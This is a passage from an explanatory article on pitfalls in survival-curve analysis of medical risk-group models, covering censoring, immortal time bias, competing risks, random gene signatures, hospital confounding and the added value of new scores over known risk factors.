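In *Permutation Tests Based on the Copula‐Graphic Estimator*, Baur, Pauly and Emura (2026) measured this problem by simulating two groups with identical survival, in which patients who would die early also tended to leave the study early. When censoring followed the same pattern in both groups, the log-rank test's false positive rate stayed close to the nominal 5%. With 150 patients in each group and censoring set at about 50% in one group and 25% in the other, the rate was 70.7%.

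It therefore helps to compare how many patients were censored in each group, and when. *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma* does this for a trial that compared giving a cancer drug before and after surgery with giving it only after. In the first six months, the trial censored 17.5% of patients (27 people) in the before-and-after arm and 11.9% (19 people) in the after-only arm. The commentary suggests that side effects may have led frailer patients to drop out. That is plausible, but a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six, so it justifies investigating but doesn't prove bias.

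Missing survival data can have the same effect as losing patients at the start of follow-up. In the bile duct cancer study by Zhuo and colleagues, nearly half of the patients had no survival data, so the validation result is trustworthy only if these patients had similar prospects to the other patients in their risk group.

### Follow-up that differs by hospital or period

A model can learn to recognise where or when a patient was treated, for example from the look of a scanner's images. Its risk groups may then differ in follow-up as well as in health. The log-rank test allows groups to have different censoring, so a difference in follow-up is harmless by itself, but it distorts the curves when survival also varies with the date of treatment.

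Suppose hospitals A and B each treat 400 patients, 200 in an early period and 200 in a recent one. Early patients have a 40% risk of dying in each year of follow-up, and a better treatment cuts this to 10% for recent patients. Survival is the same at both hospitals, but hospital B has only one year of records for its recent patients. The model labels everyone from hospital B high-risk.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
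|---|---|---|
| Deaths / at risk, year 1 | 100 / 400 | 100 / 400 |
| Deaths / at risk, year 2 | 66 / 300 | 48 / 120 |
| Two-year survival on the curve | 58.5% | 45% |
| True two-year survival | 58.5% | 58.5% |

The log-rank p-value is 0.04, although the two hospitals' patients do equally well. In the second year, hospital B's curve depends entirely on patients who had the older treatment. *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* describes the same pattern in a register of kidney transplant patients. Survival improved over the decades, and the patients who entered early had the longest follow-up and contributed more of the deaths.

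A stratified log-rank test solves the problem here by calculating the expected deaths separately for each period and then adding them up, and its statistic would be zero. Weighting would not work, because hospital B has no recent patients in the second year who could be given extra weight. Hospital B's curve for all patients should stop at one year, when survival is 75% at both hospitals.

### The right-hand end of the curve

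The most striking gap between survival curves is often at the far right, where few patients remain and each death lowers a curve a lot. Suppose 100 patients start, 40 die, and censoring then removes all but four of the survivors. The curve is at 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. One more death lowers it to 45% and widens the interval to about 18% to 72%.

A flat stretch can also make the danger appear to have passed when it hasn't. If five patients remain and each has a 45% chance of dying in the next year, there is still about a one-in-twenty chance that all five survive and the curve stays flat. The usual confidence band doesn't reflect this uncertainty because its variance formula adds a term only when someone dies, so the band stays the same width along the flat stretch however many patients are censored.

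Readers therefore need the numbers at risk, which many papers print in a table under the plot, as well as the band. Zabor and colleagues suggest ending the plot once any group has fewer than about five patients still at risk. In their example of 228 people with lung cancer, one woman and two men were still at risk at 30 months, so they recommend ending the plot at 24 months.

Morris, Jarvis and colleagues (2019), in *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research*, worry that readers put too much weight on late differences. They checked the plots from 50 trials in four leading medical journals. Of these, 47 gave the numbers at risk, but only five showed any confidence interval. In their survey of 1,274 people, mostly statisticians and clinicians, 83% preferred a table that adds running totals of events and censored patients to the numbers at risk. Such a table is especially useful for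 risk groups because it makes it easy to see whether one group is losing patients faster.

Most of the events that contribute to a log-rank p-value usually happen early, so a small p-value does not make a late gap between the curves more reliable. A highly significant result can come almost entirely from the first two years, even if the curves look furthest apart in year eight.

### How long was the follow-up?

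Papers often report median follow-up, but they can calculate it in several ways. The median time for all patients underestimates follow-up, because patients who die early count as having had little of it. The reverse Kaplan-Meier method avoids this by treating censoring as the event and death as censoring, so a patient who dies counts as someone who would have been followed for at least that long.

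For the ten invented patients in the first section, the median time is 8 months for everyone and 11.5 months for the four censored patients. The reversed curve falls to 0.875 at month 5, 0.7 at month 9 and 0.35 at month 14, so the reverse Kaplan-Meier median is 14 months. In a real group of ovarian cancer patients, Clark and colleagues obtained medians of 1.7, 3.2 and 5.3 years by the same three methods. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* describes the reverse method as preferable and recommends that researchers name the method they used.

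Drawing a reversed curve for each risk group shows whether follow-up differs between them. *New methods for estimating follow-up rates in cohort studies* warns that early events affect this curve. In its example, two cohorts of 100 people each lose 30 to dropout in the second year, but one has had 30 events by then and the other 10. The reversed curve falls to about 57% in the first cohort (40 of 70) and 67% in the second (60 of 90). The criticism is fair if the aim is to count lost patients, but for judging a survival curve the lower figure seems reasonable, because dropout removed a larger share of the people who could still have an event.

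### Turning survival into a yes-or-no label

Censoring causes a different problem when researchers replace survival times with a label such as "alive at one year". Suppose 20 of 100 patients die in the first six months. At six months, follow-up ends for 40 of the 80 survivors for reasons unrelated to their health, and 10 of the remaining 40 die in the next six months. The Kaplan-Meier method correctly estimates one-year survival as 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

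Dropping the censored patients leaves 60 people, half of whom died, so survival appears to be 50%. This removes only people who survived for six months and keeps everyone who died before then. Counting the censored patients as survivors gives 70%, because it assumes that none of the 40 died later in the year.

These mistakes can also bias a model trained on the data. If one hospital has only six months of follow-up, its only patients with a known one-year outcome are those who died. Dropping the others leaves only deaths from that hospital, so a model that can identify the hospital will learn to associate it with a high risk of death. If the censored patients are counted as survivors instead, the model will learn to associate the hospital with an unusually low risk.

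*An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* compared four simple ways of making such labels, on partly synthetic data and 21 real prediction problems. When sicker patients were more likely to be lost, dropping only the patients who were lost before having the event gave poorly calibrated models that ranked patients much worse. Dropping every lost patient, including those who had the event before they were lost, worked well. Researchers cannot use this rule when the event is death, because nobody knows which of the dead would later have dropped out. In the real data, the choice of method made little difference to how well the models ranked patients for one-year outcomes but more for three-year outcomes, possibly because more patients were lost by then.

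Shi and colleagues recommend survival models that use the actual times, or weighting if the outcome of interest is yes-or-no. In the example, half the patients who survived six months were then censored, so weighting counts each of the 40 who remained twice. Ten of those 40 died, so the weighted data have 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 deaths among 20 + 2 × 40 = 100 patients, and estimated survival returns to 60%.

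### Groups defined after the clock starts

A patient's group sometimes depends on something that happens during follow-up, such as a response to treatment, a side effect or a later scan. Patients can join such a group only if they live long enough for that event to happen. Their survival up to then is guaranteed, and a curve that starts at treatment wrongly includes that time in the group's survival. Researchers call this guaranteed-time bias or immortal time bias.

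Suppose 100 patients start treatment and 20 die within three months. The other 80 then have a scan, and a model labels 40 of them "responders" at random. Ten of the 40 responders and ten of the other 40 die by the end of the year. One-year survival among the responders is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If everyone else counts as a non-responder, their survival is 30 out of 60, or 50%, because that group includes the 20 patients who died before the scan. With deaths recorded at three months and one year, the log-rank statistic is 8.3 and the p-value is 0.004.

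Cross-validation, a held-out test set and a corrected p-value would not prevent this bias, because the error is in the definition of the groups. Shi and colleagues note that statisticians have warned about it for decades, but that it still appears in papers submitted to their journal. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* (Weymann, Krebs and Regier, 2024) cites a review of studies that used a national cancer database, in which nearly 40% of the studies at risk of the bias did not adjust for it.

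One remedy is a landmark analysis, which measures survival from a later, fixed time and includes only patients who are still alive and under observation at that time. Patients are grouped using only what is known by then. In the example, a landmark at three months leaves 40 responders and 40 non-responders. Ten patients in each group die, and the difference between the groups disappears.

A landmark analysis excludes early deaths, and its result applies only to people who reach the landmark. In *A quasi-bridge to surgery approach for stage IV obstructive colon cancer*, a 90-day landmark excluded 14 of 53 patients. All 16 patients in the "quasi-bridge to surgery" group reached it, but only 6 of the 15 who received palliative care alone did. The adjusted hazard ratio between these two groups after the landmark was 0.005, which would mean a death rate 200 times lower. The study concludes that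 guaranteed time alone does not explain the survival advantage. That may well be right, but a ratio this extreme, from 39 patients, is not a believable treatment effect. A landmark also does not correct for doctors choosing fitter patients for surgery.

A late landmark excludes more deaths, while an early one puts many patients in the wrong group. *Cutaneous immune-related adverse events independently predict overall survival with a grade-dependent association* set its landmark at 2.2 months, the median time at which skin reactions to a cancer treatment appeared. About half of the patients with a reaction developed it later, so those still in the analysis were counted as having had none. This probably made any real difference between the groups look smaller. Weymann and colleagues say that estimates can be highly sensitive to the landmark, but that few researchers try more than one. *Early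 objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival* is an exception, with landmarks at 7 and 13 weeks.

The avelumab study also used the other main remedy, a time-varying analysis, which moves patients between groups when their status changes. Everyone starts as a non-responder, and patients join the responders' risk set only on the day they respond. In the example, all 100 patients are non-responders when the first 20 die, so those deaths contribute nothing to O − E. The later deaths are split equally between the groups, so the log-rank statistic is again zero.

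This method keeps all patients and deaths in the analysis, but it requires the date of every response. It also can't be shown in an ordinary Kaplan-Meier plot, because group membership changes over time. Neither remedy gives doctors a forecast they could use at the start of treatment, when they do not yet know who will respond.

Guaranteed time can affect a whole dataset too. Patients may have a genetic test months or years after diagnosis, and a model that needs the test result can only include people who lived to have it. Counting survival from diagnosis then overestimates survival for all patients. If one risk group tended to have the test later, it also makes that group look better than the other. Researchers can instead count survival from the test, or count it from diagnosis but include each patient in the risk set only from the date of the test.

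Zabor and colleagues note that studies of recurrence often mistakenly censor patients on the date they were last known to be alive. If a patient's last clear scan was at 12 months and the patient telephoned the clinic at 24, the patient is known to have been free of recurrence only up to month 12. The frequency of scans can also distort the curves. If doctors scan high-risk patients every three months and low-risk patients once a year, they will find recurrences about 1.5 months late on average in the high-risk group and 6 months late in the low-risk group. The high-risk patients will then seem to relapse sooner even if they do not.

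### Competing events

Patients can also have a competing event, which makes the event under study impossible. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer have a cancer recurrence. Researchers often treat competing events as ordinary censoring, but the Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censored patients could still have the event under study later.

Suppose 50 of 100 cancer patients die of other causes, and 25 of the remaining 50 then relapse. Treating the deaths as censoring gives a curve that falls from 1 to 0.5, which suggests that 50% of patients relapse, although only 25% do.

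A cumulative incidence curve gives the right answer. It rises with each relapse by the share of patients still free of every event, multiplied by the share of those at risk who relapse at that time:

$$\hat F(t)=\sum_{t_i\le t}\hat S(t_{i-1})\,\frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of relapses at time $t_i$, $n_i$ is the number of patients at risk, and $\hat S(t_{i-1})$ is the share who had neither relapsed nor died just before $t_i$. In the example, the result is 0.5 × 25/50 = 0.25.

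*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) describes 81 patients who had intensive treatment before a stem cell transplant. The Kaplan-Meier estimates of their three-year risk were 58% for death from the treatment and 50% for relapse. These add up to 108%, which is impossible because each patient could count towards only one of the two. The correct figures were 50% and 30%.

The error differs between groups, which matters when a model separates patients partly by age or frailty. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove in *Competing Risks* that the false share of the estimated risk by a given time equals the chance that a competing event comes first, among patients who would otherwise have had the event by that time. In the example above, this share is one half. Neural networks trained with competing events treated as censoring make the same error, so using a more flexible model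 does not help.

Jeanselme and colleagues also tested this on 4,434 people in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease. Among those aged 50 or over, 25.6% died of something else before developing cardiovascular disease, compared with 11.0% of younger people. Handling these deaths correctly made the best model's predicted risks more accurate at one year but not at ten, even though the overestimate from mishandling them should grow with time. The ranking of patients hardly changed, so groups based on it would stay much the same, but the risks that doctors read off the groups' curves could change.

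The log-rank test is still valid when competing events count as censoring. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* explains that the test then compares only the rate of relapse among patients who are still at risk. Gray's test compares the cumulative incidence curves instead. *Testing the treatment effect on competing causes of death* describes how Gray's test keeps patients who had a competing event in the risk set, which counts them as not having relapsed. When there are no competing events, the two tests give the same result.

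The log-rank test and Gray's test can give very different results. Suppose the 100 patients in the example are one risk group, and a second group of 100 has 50 relapses and no deaths from other causes. Half of the patients at risk relapse in each group, so the log-rank statistic is zero. The cumulative incidence of relapse is 25% in the first group and 50% in the second, and Gray's test gives a statistic of about 13 (p ≈ 0.0003). A figure that shows only relapse would make the first group look better off, although half of its patients died of other causes.

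Researchers can avoid competing events by combining relapse and death into one outcome, but this may hide effects that go in opposite directions. In another transplant study that Kim describes, gentler treatment before the transplant was associated with fewer treatment-related deaths (hazard ratio 0.57) but more relapses (hazard ratio 1.71). The hazard ratio for the combined outcome was 1.16, which was not significant (p = 0.4). Plotting a separate cumulative incidence curve for each event is better.

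### How far could dependent censoring change the result?

Researchers cannot detect dependent censoring from the data, so they can only ask how much of it would change their conclusion. The simplest approach is to consider the extremes. In the example with 20 missing patients, one-year survival is 60% if they all died and 80% if none did. These bounds require no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful. In the tongue cancer study, 71% of patients were censored, so bounds for the later years would cover most of the possible range.

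A tipping-point analysis is usually more informative. In the useless model's groups, 40 of the 100 high-risk patients died, as did 20 of the 80 low-risk patients with follow-up. If the 20 missing low-risk patients had died at the same rate as those 80, there would have been 5 deaths among them, and the p-value would be 0.02. With 6 deaths it would be 0.04, and with 7 just above 0.05. The result is very fragile, because two more deaths than expected among the missing patients would make the difference non-significant.

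This calculation treats the filled-in outcomes as known, which makes the p-values somewhat too small. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in the missing outcomes at random many times, under a stated assumption about how much worse or better the missing patients fared. It then includes the variation between the results in the uncertainty.

Baur and colleagues use the copula-graphic estimator, a version of the Kaplan-Meier curve that assumes a chosen degree of dependence between the times of death and censoring. They measure this dependence with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when the two times are unrelated and 1 when patients who leave earlier always die earlier. In the simulation where the log-rank test had 70.7% false positives, a permutation test based on this estimator had 5.4% when it assumed the correct τ of 0.5 and 86.3% when it assumed a τ of 0.

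In real data, nobody knows the correct τ. Baur and colleagues choose it by trying several values and comparing how well the resulting models predict. This method is doubtful because the usual measures of prediction also depend on assumptions about censoring, and because those measures barely changed with the assumed τ in their own simulations. It is safer to show the curves for a range of values, such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so readers can see whether the groups still differ.

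Finding out what happened to the missing patients is better than any of these analyses. A search of a national death register could determine the outcomes of the 20 patients in the example, and even a partial search would show whether they died more often than the other patients.

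## Do the groups add anything to known risk factors?

Risk groups may add nothing to what doctors already know, even when follow-up is complete and the test is fair. A model that predicts survival from scans or gene activity may mainly have learned to recognise the cancer's stage, the patient's age, the size of the tumour or the hospital that supplied the data. The difference in survival between its groups is then real, but doctors could have predicted it without the model.

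Suppose 200 patients have early cancer, of whom 10% die within a year, and 200 have advanced cancer, of whom 40% die within a year. A model labels 20% of the early cases and 80% of the advanced cases "high risk", and among patients at the same stage, the label is unrelated to survival.

| Stage | High-risk deaths / patients | Low-risk deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 / 40 | 16 / 160 |
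| Advanced | 64 / 160 | 16 / 40 |
| All | 68 / 200 | 32 / 200 |

For all patients together, the log-rank statistic is 17.2 and the p-value is 0.00003, but within each stage the two groups have exactly the same death rate. The groups also separate patients by risk less well than stage does, with death rates of 34% and 16% instead of 40% and 10%.

This is harder to notice when a model combines several kinds of data. The main model in the tongue cancer study used the pathology report and the patient's age as well as MRI scans, so its survival curves do not show how much the scans contributed.

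### Signatures made of random genes

In the classic demonstration, *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) used data from 295 patients, 79 of whom had died. They studied gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity researchers combine into a score. For each signature, they combined the genes' activity into the weighted sum that varied most between patients (the first principal component) and split the patients at its median.

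Venet and colleagues first tested three gene signatures that had no plausible link to cancer. One came from the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, another from the location of skin cells on the body, and the third from the brains of mice that had suffered "social defeat". All three were significantly associated with survival. The researchers then picked genes at random, and more than 90% of the random signatures with over 100 genes were significant too.

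These results are not flukes. Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and 58% of the measured genes were correlated with cell division, or proliferation. A large random signature therefore contains many genes that each carry a little information about proliferation, and combining them averages out much of the rest. If each gene has a correlation of ρ with proliferation and the genes share nothing else, a score that combines n of them has a correlation of about

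$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho^2}}$$

With ρ = 0.2, this gives 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100.

Venet and colleagues also compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Of the 47, 28 were not significantly better than the random ones, and 11 did worse than the median random signature. To find out how much of the signatures' association with survival was due to proliferation, they built an index from 131 genes whose activity follows that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. They then subtracted the part of each gene's activity that the index predicted. This removed most of the association, although a few signatures remained strong. Subtracting a shuffled version of the index had no such effect, so the adjustment had not simply damaged the data.

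Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not solve the problem, because so many other genes carry the same information. Shuffling the patients' outcomes does not solve it either, because it breaks the link between survival and every gene, and so tests only whether a signature is related to survival at all. Most random signatures would pass an ordinary test of that kind. The same limit applies to *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, in which Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019) shuffled the patients' group labels. They found that 40 of 48 signatures did better with the real labels than in any of the shuffled data, and they take this as support for the published signatures.

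### Objections and a second cohort

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objected that the three unrelated signatures had hazard ratios of only 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8. They also objected that the analysis did not account for the direction of the association, whereas a biological theory normally predicts which patients will do worse. Their third objection was that the analysis tested those signatures in a single cohort, and a signature that succeeds by chance in one cohort should fail in others.

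The objection about direction is fair, but it does not fully explain why so many random signatures are significant. Venet and colleagues generated a random counterpart for each of 1,890 signatures in a public database, and 77% of the random signatures were significant. If half of those pointed the wrong way, about 38% of all the random signatures would still be significant in the right direction, compared with 2.5% by chance.

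The main findings also held in a second cohort of 380 patients, 96 of whom had died. The share of signatures in the public database that were significantly associated with overall survival fell from 67% to 52%. Only 29% of the published breast cancer signatures beat the best 5% of random ones, down from 40%. Hazard ratios were clearly lower, so the associations did look unusually strong in the first cohort.

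Liu and colleagues retested the social-defeat signature in other patients, all with HER2-positive tumours, and obtained hazard ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1. Venet and colleagues note that proliferation predicts survival mostly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, which only about half of HER2-positive tumours have. A signature that works by tracking proliferation could therefore be expected to do badly in this retest.

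Both research groups recommend comparing a new signature with 1,000 random ones of the same size. Liu and colleagues did this for their own 17-gene signature, which ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd in three comparisons. These rankings are much better evidence than a small log-rank p-value.

### Five million random signatures

Haider, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, trained a 36-gene signature on 70 patients with pancreatic cancer and tested it in four other cohorts. They had selected the 36 genes from a pool of 225, so for comparison they drew more than five million random sets of 225 genes and trained a signature from each in the same way. After correction for multiple tests, 1,138 of the random signatures were significant in each of three cohorts, and none were significant in the fourth.

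The fourth cohort had only 30 patients, too few to show that random signatures eventually fail. The 36-gene signature failed there too, with a hazard ratio of 1.25 and a p-value of 0.57. Across all the cohorts, only 0.19% of the five million random signatures outperformed the 36-gene signature. It is therefore much better than a typical random signature, although about 9,500 random signatures did better.

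### Scans that measure tumour volume

For scans, a similar control is to scramble the image by shuffling the brightness values of its voxels (three-dimensional pixels). This destroys the tumour's texture but keeps its outline and volume. If a model predicts equally well from scrambled images, texture is not contributing to its predictions.

*Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019) used scrambled images to test a well-known signature of four features from CT scans. The signature had a C-index of 0.64 in patients from outside the original study. With scrambled images, the C-index was still 0.64 for head and neck cancer and 0.60 for lung cancer. Tumour volume alone also had a C-index of 0.64, and three of the four features were strongly correlated with it. *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) reports that three other studies had already validated the signature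 externally. Those validations did not reveal its dependence on tumour volume, because larger tumours also carry a higher risk in new patients.

Some image features depend on volume by definition. "Energy", for example, is the sum of the squared brightness values, so it grows with the number of voxels. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) compares each feature's values in the original and scrambled images, and classifies the feature as uninformative about texture if the two agree almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation above 0.9).

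Other studies suggest that the problem is common. In *Machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects*, nearly 30% of the features were strongly correlated with tumour volume, and those that did not depend on volume did not separate patients by risk. *Radiomics features of the primary tumor fail to improve prediction* examined CT and PET scans of head and neck cancers, with more than 600 patients for each type of scan, and found no feature that was reliably better than volume. A model can still do better than volume alone. The best models in *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* were only moderately correlated with volume, but their additional information came from medical records.

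### Slides that identify the hospital

Microscope slides carry traces of the hospital that prepared them, such as stain strength and scanner settings. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to identify the hospital from slides of six cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas. The average AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.998 across the cancers, and it stayed above 0.85 after software evened out the colours.

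Recognising which hospital a slide came from helps a model to predict survival if hospitals treat different patients. Cancer stage varied between hospitals for all six cancers. Howard and colleagues therefore compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that keeps all of a hospital's patients in the same fold, so that a model is never trained on slides from the hospitals used to test it. For one type of lung cancer, the AUC for predicting three-year survival without progression fell from 0.589 to 0.485, which is no better than chance. For head and neck cancer, it fell from 0.614 to 0.548.

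Adjusting for age, stage and sex may not remove this bias, because hospitals also differ in other ways, including the treatments they offer. But keeping hospitals separate in the analysis can hide a real biological association that is present in only one of them.

Pathology foundation models, which learn general features from very large collections of slides, are now a common starting point for survival models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre still substantially influenced every model tested. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported* (2026) used five such models to predict whether a tumour had many mutations. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 overall, but only 0.60 to 0.69 among patients from the same site. Part of this drop reflects differences between cancer types rather than between sites, because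 each site code covers a single type of cancer.

*Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* recommends showing that a model predicts outcomes within each hospital. The same test can be done among patients with similar stage, age or volume.

### Checking for new information

The simplest check is to draw the high-risk and low-risk Kaplan-Meier curves separately for each stage. In the example at the start of this section, the two curves would coincide in both stages. If the curves instead separate within each stage, the groups contain information that stage does not capture.

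Each stage has fewer events than the whole cohort, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. *Deep Multiple Instance Learning Model to Predict Outcome of Pancreatic Cancer* divided patients into two groups by clinical risk. A score from microscope images added information about overall survival in both groups, but added information about progression only in the lower-risk group. The lack of a progression result in the higher-risk group may be due to chance, so it does not show that the score is useless for those patients.

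The stratified log-rank test, which removed the false difference between hospitals A and B in the last section, can also combine the stages into a single result. If s stands for the stage, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{\left[\sum_s (O_s-E_s)\right]^2}{\sum_s V_s}$$

In the example, the expected number of high-risk deaths equals the observed number in both early cancer (4) and advanced cancer (64), so the statistic is zero. This test works well for one or two factors with a few categories each. Four stages, three age groups and five hospitals would give 60 strata, many with too few patients to contribute anything.

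A Cox model can adjust for more factors. Polley and Dignam recommend fitting one model with the known factors alone and another that adds the new score, then comparing them with a likelihood ratio test. The likelihood L measures how well a model fits the data, and the test statistic is

$$2\,(\ln L_{\text{with score}}-\ln L_{\text{without score}})$$

If the score adds nothing, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. As with the log-rank test, the patients must not have been used to build the score. Polley and Dignam add that choosing a cut-off from the outcomes exaggerates the new marker's effect in such a model and makes the known factors look less important.

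The Cox model also needs to include the known factors in enough detail. If it includes age only as "under 60" or "60 and over", a score that tracks exact age will seem to add information.

Haider and colleagues' 36-gene signature still predicted survival after adjustment for stage and tumour grade. Its hazard ratio was 2.06 before adjustment and 2.21 after, although the confidence interval widened to 1.17–4.16. Adjusting for stage was a weak test because stage itself barely predicted survival in these patients.

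*Integrating computed tomography image features improves clinical prediction models* added image features to a clinical model for cancer of the upper throat. The gains for overall survival and progression-free survival were small and not significant. For recurrence at the original site, the likelihood ratio test gave p = 0.02, but a Bonferroni correction for three outcomes would raise this to 0.06.

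### Why an adjusted p-value does not measure added accuracy

A score that is statistically significant in a Cox model adjusted for known risk factors probably contains some new information, but the p-value does not measure whether predictions improve by a useful amount. Suppose the known factors give a C-index of about 0.725, and a new score, unrelated to them, has an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.1 per standard deviation. With 2,000 events, the p-value would typically be about 0.00002, but a rough calculation suggests that adding the score would raise the C-index by less than 0.001.

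It is therefore better to measure the change in predictions directly, in held-out patients. De Bin, Herold and Boulesteix (2014), in *Added predictive value of omics data*, did this for gene scores in two types of leukaemia. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an outcome and what happened (1 or 0), and combined it over the follow-up period. Lower scores mean better predictions.

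De Bin and colleagues fitted their models to 163 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and tested them on 79 others, 33 of whom died. The gene score was significant after adjustment for age, sex and two mutations (p = 0.031). Adding it raised the C-index from 0.605 to 0.631, which means the combined model ranked patients slightly better. But the Brier score worsened from 0.181 to 0.190 because the predicted probabilities were less accurate. The model gave the gene score too much weight because the same 163 patients were used to build the score and to set its weight.

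To test the score more fairly, they refitted the models by repeated cross-validation within the 79 patients. They did the same with a different gene score in 131 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

| | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted p-value of the gene score | 0.031 | 0.00009 |
| Brier score with no predictors | 0.208 | 0.142 |
| Brier score with clinical factors | 0.191 | 0.113 |
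| Brier score with clinical factors and gene score | 0.188 | 0.101 |

The gene score clearly improved predictions for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. For acute myeloid leukaemia, the improvement was so small that it would be hard to justify the cost of measuring 86 gene probes.

A permutation test can show whether such an improvement is larger than chance would produce. Researchers should shuffle only the new features between patients, keeping each patient's survival, age, stage and hospital together. After each shuffle, they retrain the combined model and record how much it improves on the clinical one. Shuffling the outcomes, as in the kidney cancer study, would not work here because it would also break the link between survival and stage.

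If the new features are related to stage or hospital, it is better to shuffle them only among patients with the same stage and hospital. Otherwise, shuffling also removes those relationships, and the real features may perform better than the shuffled ones merely because they contain more detailed information about stage.

A model that adds no information can still be useful if it is cheaper or faster than the existing tests. For example, a program that estimated tumour grade from a slide could help a hospital with too few pathologists. The researchers would then need to show that its grades match the pathologists' grades, and survival curves are an indirect way to do that.

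### Prognosis and treatment benefit

Survival curves for risk groups show prognosis, meaning how patients fare under the care they received. They do not show whether a treatment works better in one group than in the other. The curves alone therefore do not establish that high-risk patients should have a stronger treatment, as researchers sometimes suggest.

Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.7 in both groups, and five-year survival without it is 90% in the low-risk group and 50% in the high-risk group. The drug raises survival to about 93% in the low-risk group and 62% in the high-risk group, gains of about 3 and 12 percentage points. Prognosis can therefore help patients decide whether the side effects are worthwhile, provided there is good evidence that the drug works in both groups.

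To find out whether the relative effect differs, researchers need an interaction test. They fit a Cox model with terms for the risk group G, the treatment T and their product:

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 G+\beta_2 T+\beta_3 GT}$$

G is 1 for high-risk patients and T is 1 for treated ones. The treatment's hazard ratio is $e^{\beta_2}$ in the low-risk group and $e^{\beta_2+\beta_3}$ in the high-risk group, so the test is whether $\beta_3$ differs from zero.

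A common mistake is to test the treatment separately in each group and compare the p-values. Suppose each group has 100 deaths, and the treatment's hazard ratio is 0.6 in the high-risk group (p = 0.01) and 0.8 in the low-risk group (p = 0.26). An interaction test, which compares the two hazard ratios directly, gives p = 0.31, so there is no good evidence that the effects differ, even though only the first is statistically significant.

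De Bin and colleagues found a similar contrast between women and men with acute myeloid leukaemia. The adjusted p-value for the gene score was 0.004 in women and 0.75 in men, but the interaction test gave only weak evidence that the score's effect differed between the sexes (p = 0.0499). De Bin and colleagues sensibly drew no conclusion, because there were only 16 deaths among the women and 17 among the men, and they knew of no medical explanation.

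Interaction tests need many events. With groups of equal size, detecting a given ratio between two hazard ratios takes about four times as many events as detecting a single hazard ratio of the same size. For the ratio of 0.75 in the drug example, 80% power requires about 1,500 deaths.

The data should preferably come from a randomised trial, with risk groups defined from measurements made before treatment. With ordinary hospital records, doctors may have given the stronger treatment to fitter patients, and done so more often in one risk group than in the other. Liu and colleagues report that patients with their high-risk signature were resistant to chemotherapy alone but responded when doctors added the drug trastuzumab. This is a plausible lead, but the analysis was retrospective, and patients who received trastuzumab may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

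## What further evidence shows that groups stratify risk?

A grouping can add information beyond stage and age and still be of little use to a doctor. To act on the label "high risk", a doctor needs to know the probability of the event within a stated period, estimated accurately for new patients. This probability must differ enough between the groups to change a decision, and a second slide or scan from the same patient should give the same label.

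Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, advise against using the log-rank test to validate risk groups, because it tests "a silly null hypothesis" that the groups have identical survival. They recommend the Kaplan-Meier plots that Krstajic criticised, but only as informal evidence. *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer* also advises against using p-values to measure separation.

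### The risk in each group at a stated time

A group's absolute risk at a chosen time is one minus the height of its Kaplan-Meier curve, or the height of its cumulative incidence curve if there are competing events. This estimate needs a confidence interval, which researchers can calculate from the variance formula in the first section.

*External validation of a digital pathology-based multimodal artificial intelligence-derived prognostic model* (Parker, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,167 men with advanced prostate cancer from four trials in the STAMPEDE programme. A model from the company Artera scored each man from biopsy images, age and clinical measurements. The table shows the paper's estimates of the risk of dying from prostate cancer within five years, with 95% intervals.

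| Disease at the start | Lower three quarters of scores | Top quarter of scores |
|---|---|---|
| No metastases, lymph nodes clear | 3% (2 to 4) | 11% (7 to 15) |
| No metastases, cancer in lymph nodes | 11% (8 to 14) | 20% (13 to 26) |
| Metastases, low volume | 27% (23 to 31) | 43% (36 to 51) |
| Metastases, high volume | 48% (44 to 52) | 68% (62 to 75) |

The hazard ratio between the top quarter and the rest was 2.12 in men without metastases and 1.62 in men with them. The gap in risk was nevertheless larger in men with metastases, at 16 to 20 percentage points compared with 8 or 9. The label "top quarter" means little without the stage of the disease, since it can mean a risk of 11% or 68%.

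A smaller gap in risk between groups is sometimes more useful than a larger one. The difference between a risk of 3% and 11% could decide whether a man accepts a drug with serious side effects, whereas men with a risk of 48% or 68% might all want the strongest treatment available.

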